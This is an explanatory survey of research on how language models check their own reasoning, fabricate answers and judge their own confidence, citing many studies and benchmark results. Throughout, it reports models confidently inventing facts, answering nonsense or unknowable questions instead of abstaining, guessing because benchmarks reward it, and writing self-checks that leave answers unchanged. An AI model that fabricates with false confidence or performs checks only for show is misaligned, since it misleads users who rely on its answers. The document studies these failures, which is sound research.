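Expressions of doubt like this one made up about 15% of sentences in unedited chains. They became more common right after an edit, especially a false or irrelevant one, and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. They were slightly more common in chains that ended in a right answer. When another model paraphrased the earlier steps without changing their content, the share of doubtful sentences afterwards fell to about 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other edit. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. This is plausible, but the paraphrases also changed other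 features of the style, and the models may have copied a brisk style that omitted useful work as well as doubt. Deleting only the doubtful sentences would better isolate the effect of doubt.

A wrong step lengthened the rest of the chain by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step, so the extra length did not come from fixing an error. The Wikipedia passages lengthened chains more, by 53% to 665%.

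Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models, including some leading commercial ones, on GSM8K. They gave each model the first steps of a solution, with or without an arithmetic error, and asked it to complete the rest. Each score comes from 100 problems.

| | Correct steps | Steps with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
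| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half of the total. The supplied solution gave the sum as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. On another problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash labeled the planted error a typo and corrected it, while Mistral Large recomputed the right value without identifying the wrong number.

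The models did not write the supplied steps themselves, and a small model may have continued from 54 because it was prompted to complete the solution. Both studies still found that larger models recover better. The results also suggest that Tsui's finding applies less to newer models, since the best models of early 2026 rarely missed an error planted in school arithmetic.

### A check or a turn of phrase?

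Researchers sometimes measure self-checking by looking for certain phrases. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026), for instance, counts a response as reflective if it contains an expression such as "wait", "hold on" or "let me check". A model could have learned to write these phrases where reasoning models usually do, without checking its answer.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models write after reaching a first answer. In eight models, more than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of how sensible checking would work.

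But a check that changes nothing may still be a real check, just as an accountant who re-adds a correct column should get the same total. The count also leaves out any error that a model caught before its first answer.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct experiment. The researchers leave a self-check as the model wrote it, change the numbers in the steps before it, and make the model answer right after the check. Suppose a model solves the button problem and adds "Let me check: 14 + 42 is 56, and half of that is 28". The researchers change the earlier sum from 56 to 54. If the model then answers 28, it has used the check. If it answers 27, the check had no effect, even though it was correct and came last.

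They also give every step in a chain of thought a score:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The effect is the change in the probability of the model's original answer when the researchers alter the numbers in that step. They call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, a large model from 2026, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. The researchers could also make a model use a self-check it had ignored by shifting its activations in a particular direction while it processed the check. This corrected up to about 51% of the wrong answers that resulted from ignored checks.

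A low score does not prove that a step was for show. If a model can solve an easy problem without writing out its steps, hardly any step will affect its answer. A model that must answer immediately also has no room to work out why the check and the earlier steps disagree, as a careful reader would.

The experiment shows whether a model uses the result of a check, but not whether the check would have caught an error. To test that, researchers can plant an error in one copy of a chain and a correct step in another, then let the model write its own check in each. Von Recum and colleagues did something close to this. Correct steps from another model raised less doubt than false ones did, and in one case the model wrote "Wait", went through the inserted step and concluded that it was right. The model can write "Wait" after either kind of step, but what it writes next depends on whether the step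 is wrong, as we would expect if it is really checking.

### People thinking aloud

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared models' written reasoning traces with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. They looked for 28 behaviours, including what they call self-awareness (judging one's own knowledge) and evaluation (assessing one's progress). Self-awareness was clearly present in 49% of the human recordings and 19% of the models' traces. For abstraction, the figures were 54% and 36%.

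Only 18 people took part, and the comparison used 30 traces. The people could search the web and take notes. They also spoke while the models wrote, so someone who says "this surprises me a bit" may be monitoring their work no more closely than a model that writes no such remark.

One problem is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners. A participant saw that the two corners have the same colour and that each domino covers one black and one white square, so the task is impossible. This took 166 tokens and included no spoken check. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens. It started from the false idea that colours alternate along a diagonal, then raised the possibility that the corners match and wrote "Let me check again". Despite repeated checks, it still concluded that the numbers of black and white squares were equal. It correctly answered that the task is impossible,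 but attributed this to a different imbalance, which is in fact the same one described in terms of row and column numbers.

Kargupta and colleagues also analysed about 170,000 traces to see which behaviours correlated with right answers. Evaluation was common but had almost no correlation with success, although their abstract lists it among the behaviours that do correlate. Using the right specialist knowledge correlated more strongly. On dilemmas with no clear solution, DeepSeek-R1's successful traces tended to start with self-awareness, followed by organising the problem and breaking it into parts. The annotators noticed that models often looked for contradictions but failed to respond to them, and rechecked claims they had already settled.

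None of this shows that checking is useless, because models may check more when they are struggling. Checking would then correlate with failure even if each check helped, just as people who see doctors often are less healthy than average.

### Checking proofs

A proof written in ordinary language can't be checked against an answer key. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, asked a model to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company removed this tendency through training.

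They first trained a verifier to match mathematicians' grades, where 1 means a complete proof, 0.5 one with minor errors and 0 a fatally flawed one. A second model checked that the flaws the verifier reported were real, because otherwise it could have earned full reward for the right grade while inventing the reasons. The proof writer then had to grade its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

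A hopeless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model admits that it is hopeless, and nothing if the model calls it perfect.

When the trained model chose among 32 of its own attempts at a problem, its choices scored well above the average attempt. DeepSeek's own verifier graded these attempts, so the experts' grades are better evidence. The experts credited the model with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. On problems it had not fully solved, the model usually identified real flaws in its proofs. The same model wrote and checked these proofs without outside help, though it had learned to do so from experts' grades. Its earlier tendency to approve everything was therefore not a fixed limit of language models.

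Research mathematics is harder to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that models often struggle with such proofs, and proposes making them write out the details of each step before judging it, which exposes errors that a quick reading would miss. OpenAI also had to withdraw or repair some of its October results after errors got past whatever checks it had applied.

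Lean can provide an outside check on a proof, but a person or program must first translate the proof into Lean's language. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that does this for proofs in ordinary language. In user studies that produced 137 proofs, the system rarely approved a flawed one. But of the 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false alarm rate of 27%. Lean's verdict is reliable for the translation, which may differ from the original proof, so a writer who trusts it may try to fix a proof that was already correct.

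## Confident fabrication and other revealing errors

Tests of self-checking count how many errors a model catches, but the errors themselves can also show how it works. If two people both say that 17 × 24 is 408, one may have calculated it and the other remembered it. If one says 308 and the other 400, the first probably multiplied but forgot to carry a one, and the second probably estimated. Different processes often produce the same right answer but different wrong ones, so a particular wrong answer can be much stronger evidence of which process was used than a right one.

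The best-known error of language models is confident fabrication, which most people call hallucination. The model states something false or invented with no sign of doubt.

### Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge

In June 2022 Hofstadter described in The Economist some questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. They asked when Egypt was "transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge", and it gave a date. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless". Anyone who knows what countries and bridges are would object to the second question, whereas a system that only continues text in the usual way would supply a date, because dates usually follow questions of that form. (The first question is less absurd than it looks, since a man walked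 most of the way through the Channel Tunnel in 2015.)

A LessWrong user called rictic then told GPT-3 in the prompt to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real". Willison (2022) shared the prompt in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. With it, GPT-3 rejected many nonsense questions and still answered ordinary ones. Hofstadter's result therefore showed GPT-3's default behavior and understated what it could do.

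Others on the forum replied that the announcement made the task much easier. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one question in 10,000 is nonsense, and GPT-3 has only a crude clue, such as an odd combination of words that is ten times as common in nonsense questions as in sensible ones. The clue raises the probability of nonsense from 0.01% to about 0.1%, so GPT-3 should still answer. If the announcement first raises the probability to one in three, the same clue raises it to 83%. Without the announcement, a clue would have to be about 10,000 times as common in nonsense questions to raise the probability above 50%, and finding such a clue probably takes some knowledge of countries and bridges.

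The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating the ordinary from the unusual rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) gave it three examples and let it reply "I don't know" as an alternative to answering a question or dismissing it as nonsense with "yo be real". Asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, a strange but meaningful question, it replied "yo be real". It also said it didn't know whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco. But it correctly replied "I don't know" when asked the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "yo be real" when asked the name of his pet lobster. Davis concluded that it did better than chance but was not reliable. GPT-3 seems to have had some information about which questions made sense, though it often failed to distinguish strange questions from meaningless ones.

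### Hofstadter's later views

A year later, Hofstadter had changed his mind about what such systems could do. In a 2023 interview, he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He said the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people was terrifying, and that such machines might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

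Hofstadter did not come to believe that the models were conscious. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* quotes his 2025 reply to a reader who had seen signs of consciousness in a chatbot's text. He found such passages "empty and flat" and pointed out that the models have absorbed thousands of stories about conscious robots.

These statements are compatible, because the interview was about ability and the reply was about experience. His 2022 article used the nonsense questions to argue that neural networks were not conscious, but right and wrong answers to the question about Egypt are both evidence about ability.

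### Nonsense, false premises and invented names

Early users of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples without being warned that they were nonsense. Newer tests use nonsense that is harder to spot. BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that combine real technical terms in meaningless ways, such as one about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases ("pyloric" refers to part of the stomach). Three language models judge whether each answer clearly rejects the question. According to Arena, which ranks AI models, rates of clear rejection in early 2026 ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and the highest-scoring OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, reached 48%.

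Longer reasoning did not reliably improve results, and it made them worse for several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer.

A model can also detect nonsense in a prompt and still answer as if it made sense. In the blog critique *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis objects that the benchmark's scoring mixes detection with style, since it favours models that flatly refuse to engage. A low score may therefore partly reflect how a model phrases its answer rather than a failure to detect the nonsense.

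All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score even if it couldn't tell sense from nonsense. Other tests pair false-premise questions with true-premise ones. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses several such collections, with questions such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. It reports that checking premises poorly makes a model's answers to general questions worse.

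The boundary between sense and nonsense is also less sharp than these tests suggest. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", from odd sentences that make sense in the right context. Egypt could cross the Golden Gate Bridge if it were a museum exhibit on a lorry. A cooperative reasoner might look for such a reading, but it would have no reason to invent a date for the crossing.

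Invented names avoid this difficulty, because no context supplies facts about something that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) makes new terms from fragments of existing ones and discards any that appear in a huge collection of web text. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The models made up an answer 33.6% of the time. The rate was 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 0.5% for GPT-5-nano. The smaller GPT-5-nano may have done best partly because it answers "NA" more readily, but we can't tell from invented names alone.

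### Birthdays that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The paper explains such answers in two stages, one for the initial training on text and one for what comes after it.

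The argument about the first stage compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible errors. A language model can sort the mixture by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, then it must also give a lot of probability to errors, and so it will write them. The result is

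error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart, in total, from those of the training text above the cut-off. Initial training tends to make δ small. For birthdays, the fraction is also small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If nothing in the training text helps with a set of birthdays, the model can sort true from false ones only by chance. Its sorting error is then one half, and the bound on its error rate comes close to 1.

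A model can fabricate facts even if its training text contains no falsehoods. Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new. A model that imitates the text well will produce new birthdays at about that rate, but it cannot work out the dates, so it will nearly always get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to fabricate at least 20% of the time. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, by contrast, because those appear often in the text.

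The theory does not explain all fabrication. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. A similar mismatch between model and task may explain why DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

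Reasoning can't reveal Adam Kalai's birthday, so the wrong dates are not evidence against reasoning. We still need to explain why the model didn't say that it didn't know, especially since the request gave it that option. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that a model can avoid fabrication by declining to answer.

### The cost of a wrong answer

The second part of the explanation is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Because developers use these scores to choose among models and training methods, they may choose the models that guess.

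Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The model should say "I don't know" in the second case. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule is the same as ordinary grading.

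*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers in the table are the published accuracy minus the published score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

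| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models. This suggests that most of those answers were made up on the spot, like the three birthdays, rather than drawn from false information stored in the network. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "confabulation" only for answers that vary arbitrarily in this way. The remedy also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

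The models also responded to the stated rule. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty to 0.18 when it did, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. So some of the fabrication came from the models treating the questions like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. But that doesn't explain all of it, because with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero even when told the rule. They would have done better by never answering, so they either misjudged their chances of being right or didn't act on their estimates.

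This experiment doesn't show that leaderboards caused the habit of guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions even though Anthropic's models are ranked on the same leaderboards, so developers evidently have some control over how much their models guess.

Later models still had this problem in the middle of 2026, and knowing more evidently did not ensure that a model would admit ignorance. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded until then, 57%, on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, but a fabrication rate of 86%. That rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not get right. GPT-5.5 did not get 43% of the questions right, so it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined about 6%. Artificial Analysis reported fabrication rates of 28% for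 GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### A circuit for familiar names

Anthropic's researchers found part of the mechanism behind such refusals in the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. Some features in the network represent being unable to answer, and they are active by default when someone asks a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppress them. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features turn off the refusal and Claude answers "basketball". When it mentions Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the refusal stays on and Claude says it has no information.

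The researchers then intervened. When they turned on the features for known answers artificially, Claude stated that Michael Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image-recognition paper that other people had written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but Claude apparently couldn't recall a suitable paper, so it gave a plausible one. The circuit responds to the familiarity of the name, which only roughly indicates whether the model can recall the particular fact.

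People make a similar mistake when they feel sure they know an actor's name and then say the wrong one, so this kind of fabrication is poor evidence against reasoning. The circuit suggests that Claude has a check against fabrication and can fabricate when that check misfires. The finding comes from selected examples in one model from 2024, and refusals in other models may work differently.

### Likely sentences

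An error is evidence against reasoning if a system with a general method and all the necessary information would be unlikely to make it. Giving the wrong birthday for someone doesn't qualify if the system lacks the date. A mistake in decoding a message is better evidence, because the message and the method are enough to determine the answer.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was likely English text and 13% when it was unlikely. The rule is the same for both, so a program that applied it exactly would do equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this difference because a network trained to predict text should favour probable text even where probability is irrelevant.

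The effect was smaller in OpenAI's o1 but still present. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that o1's accuracy on such ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more before answering when the right answer was an unlikely one.

This is evidence that the models weren't simply carrying out the procedure, but it doesn't rule out that they partly used it. GPT-4 may have decoded the letters unreliably and filled the gaps with likely wording, as someone reading a smudged note might, misreading unusual words more often than common ones. Guessing is sensible when the text is hard to read, but GPT-4 had a clear copy of the message. The experiment therefore counts more against reliable use of a rule than against reasoning in general. Both models are also old by now, and a model that can run code can avoid the problem altogether.

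### Facts that run in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Both questions test the same relationship. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise is her son. Text about famous people usually mentions the famous person first, so GPT-4 had probably seen many of these facts in only one order.

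To control the order, the researchers trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. Models that had learned this could say who Hawthorne was. But when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they assigned his name no higher probability than a random name.

The models could easily make this simple inference when the fact was in the prompt. They failed because they couldn't retrieve a stored fact in the reverse of the order in which they had learned it. People have a milder version of the same trouble, for example when reciting the alphabet backwards. The reversal curse is strong evidence that training doesn't automatically store the obvious consequences of what a model reads, but much weaker evidence about whether the model can reason with information in its prompt.

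### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept invalid arguments when they find the conclusion believable, which psychologists call belief bias. An example is "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, as replacing roses with cats shows. In a study by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), people accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and only 10% when it was unbelievable. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

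Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that several language models judged arguments partly by whether the conclusion was believable, much as people do. A system that used only logical form wouldn't show this belief bias, but anyone who takes it as proof that models don't reason has to conclude the same about most people.

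The similarity isn't evidence for reasoning either. A model could have picked up the bias from text written by people who had it, or it could combine logic with background knowledge, as people seem to do. We would expect roughly the same errors under both explanations, so they give little reason to favor one over the other.

### Slips on easy questions

An error on an easy question that a model has already answered correctly is harder to excuse, because the model evidently has the information and some way of using it. In December, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how many easy questions models get right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

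Very different patterns of error could produce that score. Suppose the test asked each question ten times. A model with a 99.2% chance of success on every attempt would get about 92.4% of the questions right all ten times, and its errors would be scattered randomly across the questions. Another model could get the same score by being perfect on 92.4% of the questions and usually wrong on the rest. Scattered errors are compatible with a sound general method. But if the errors were concentrated on questions that differed from the others only in a name or a number, as GPT-4's were on the Alice problem, they would be good evidence that the model had no such method.

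## Whether a model's confidence tracks its errors

Users of a model that occasionally gets easy questions wrong want to know which answers to check. The model's confidence can help if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Calibration and sensitivity

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

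A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. Another model might give 90% confidence to every right answer and 70% to every wrong one. It is miscalibrated, because its accuracy at those two levels is 100% and 0%, but anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out every error.

To measure miscalibration, researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

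calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers × |accuracy − confidence|)

The first model's error is zero. If the second is also right 80% of the time, its error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22.

The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every cut-off. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The area is 0.5 for the first model, the same as for random confidence, and 1 for the second.

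Calibration is easier to fix than sensitivity. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o by dividing the raw scores behind its probabilities by 4.1. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 98% to 72% but keeps the answers' ranking by confidence the same. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that such rescaling doesn't change the model, so it can't count as an improvement in metacognition.

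### Comparing models of unequal skill

The ROC area also has a weakness, because it tends to be higher on easier tasks. Suppose a model must judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, assumes that each review produces some amount of internal evidence, with more for positive reviews on average. The model answers "positive" if the evidence exceeds a cut-off, and an ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence is from the cut-off. On an easy task, most right answers are far from the cut-off and the few errors are close to it, so confidence separates right answers from errors well. On a hard task, many right answers are also close to the cut-off, so even an ideal observer's confidence separates them from errors less well.

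The theory measures skill at the task itself by d', the distance between the average evidence for positive and negative reviews, in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model labels as positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it labels as positive. The function z converts a share into standard deviations. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d' is about 1 − (−1) = 2.0.

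Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the model's confidence ratings. Suppose the model has a d' of 2.0, but its ratings separate right from wrong answers only as well as those of an ideal observer with a d' of 1.2. Then

meta-d' / d' = 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6

A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means they reflect only part of it. Because the ratio compares a model's confidence with its own skill, researchers can use it to compare models of unequal skill.

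Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, had three models judge whether reviews were positive and whether sentences came from speech or writing. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, over at least 10,000 trials per task. Some of the results were:

| | d' | Meta-d' | Ratio | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reviews | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
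| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reviews | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Medium, speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

GPT-5's ROC area was much lower on the second task, but its ratio hardly changed. The task was harder, and GPT-5 used the available evidence about as well as before. DeepSeek had a higher ROC area on reviews than Mistral had on speech and writing, but a lower ratio.

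The ratio depends on several assumptions. The task must have two possible answers, and the evidence for each must follow a bell curve of the same width. Confidence must also draw on the same evidence as the answer, since a model that gained information after answering could score above 1. Servajean and Servajean add that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio is fully independent of skill and of any general tendency to report high or low confidence.

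An open question such as "Who painted this?" doesn't have two fixed answers. Some researchers work around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 almost by construction. Earlier versions of that paper had used the ratio in this way. The July 2026 version replaces it with

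information that confidence gives about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness

This measure doesn't require two alternatives or bell-shaped distributions. On trivia questions, the token probabilities of four small open models removed 15% to 30% of the uncertainty about whether their answers were right.

The new version also withdraws the claim that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. The automatic scorer had often missed right answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the scores, the inverse ranking, which had been perfect, weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other.

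### Probabilities, numbers and choices

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by looking at the probabilities it assigns to its answer, asking it to state its confidence as a number, or giving it a choice where the best option depends on whether its answer is right.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and that models could distinguish questions they answered correctly from others. But token probabilities also reflect how predictable the wording is, and many companies don't let outsiders see them.

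The scale on which a model is asked to rate its confidence affects the rating it gives. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six main models on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings still clustered near the top, so the models did not simply rescale their judgements to fit the new range.

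A scale from 0 to 20 raised every model's ratio of meta-d' to d'. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. However, Dai and Wang calculated d' from the confidence ratings, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply and the advantage of the shorter scale is uncertain. The evidence for clustering is stronger because it is a simple count.

A model's confidence rating may also be a repetition of what people usually say about such questions. A choice with consequences doesn't require the model to describe itself, although the model can still make that choice out of habit.

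### Answer or delegate

Psychologists can't ask animals how sure they are, so they let an animal decline difficult trials and check whether it does so when it is uncertain. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this idea for 17 language models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

Ackerman first recorded each model's answers to science and general-knowledge questions. In the Delegate Game, the prompt showed the model how a fictional teammate had done on 50 other questions. The model could then answer each question itself or delegate it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model with useful information about its own chances of being right should delegate more often on questions it had previously got wrong.

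Many models were more likely to answer questions they had earlier got right, but the effect was small. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between an earlier right answer and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. This measure is strict, because a model may make good use of its internal signal of confidence and still score badly if that signal is inaccurate. Ackerman therefore also correlated the decisions with the model's uncertainty, measured by how widely its earlier probabilities were spread over the multiple-choice options. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

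Visible signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions to delegate at least as well, and some models misused these signs. For example, several delegated more of the questions that required a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either player would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets. Other models seldom delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, so a low score can reflect reluctance to delegate rather than a lack of information.

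The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a question and says that the model's earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman compared the result with a neutral prompt saying that the earlier response had been lost:

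score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A hypothetical model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman could rule out all three on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. These models usually switched to their second-ranked option. This is good evidence that they avoided their most likely answer, but they might have done so by avoiding the answer most people would give, which would often be the same. All the models tested changed their answers more when they had been uncertain. A model that anticipates its own answers should change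 them more when it had been confident, because confident answers are the easiest to predict.

### Keep or withdraw

The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, from April 2026, lets models take back answers they have already given. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 items on learning, calibration, social reasoning, attention, comparing magnitudes and asking for help. In the first five tasks, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet on it. The main measure is

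withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly all their answers and had gaps close to zero. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Eight models had average gaps of at least 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 39.4 points, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 31.6. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 27.9 points. But on six trick items in the learning task, 17 of the 20 models got every item wrong, and they kept and bet on every answer.

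Some of these gaps depend on very few errors. Sonnet's gap was 93 points on the magnitude task, where it got two of the 88 items wrong. The figures imply that it withdrew both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, its average gap across the five tasks would have fallen by ten points to 29.4, below Haiku's.

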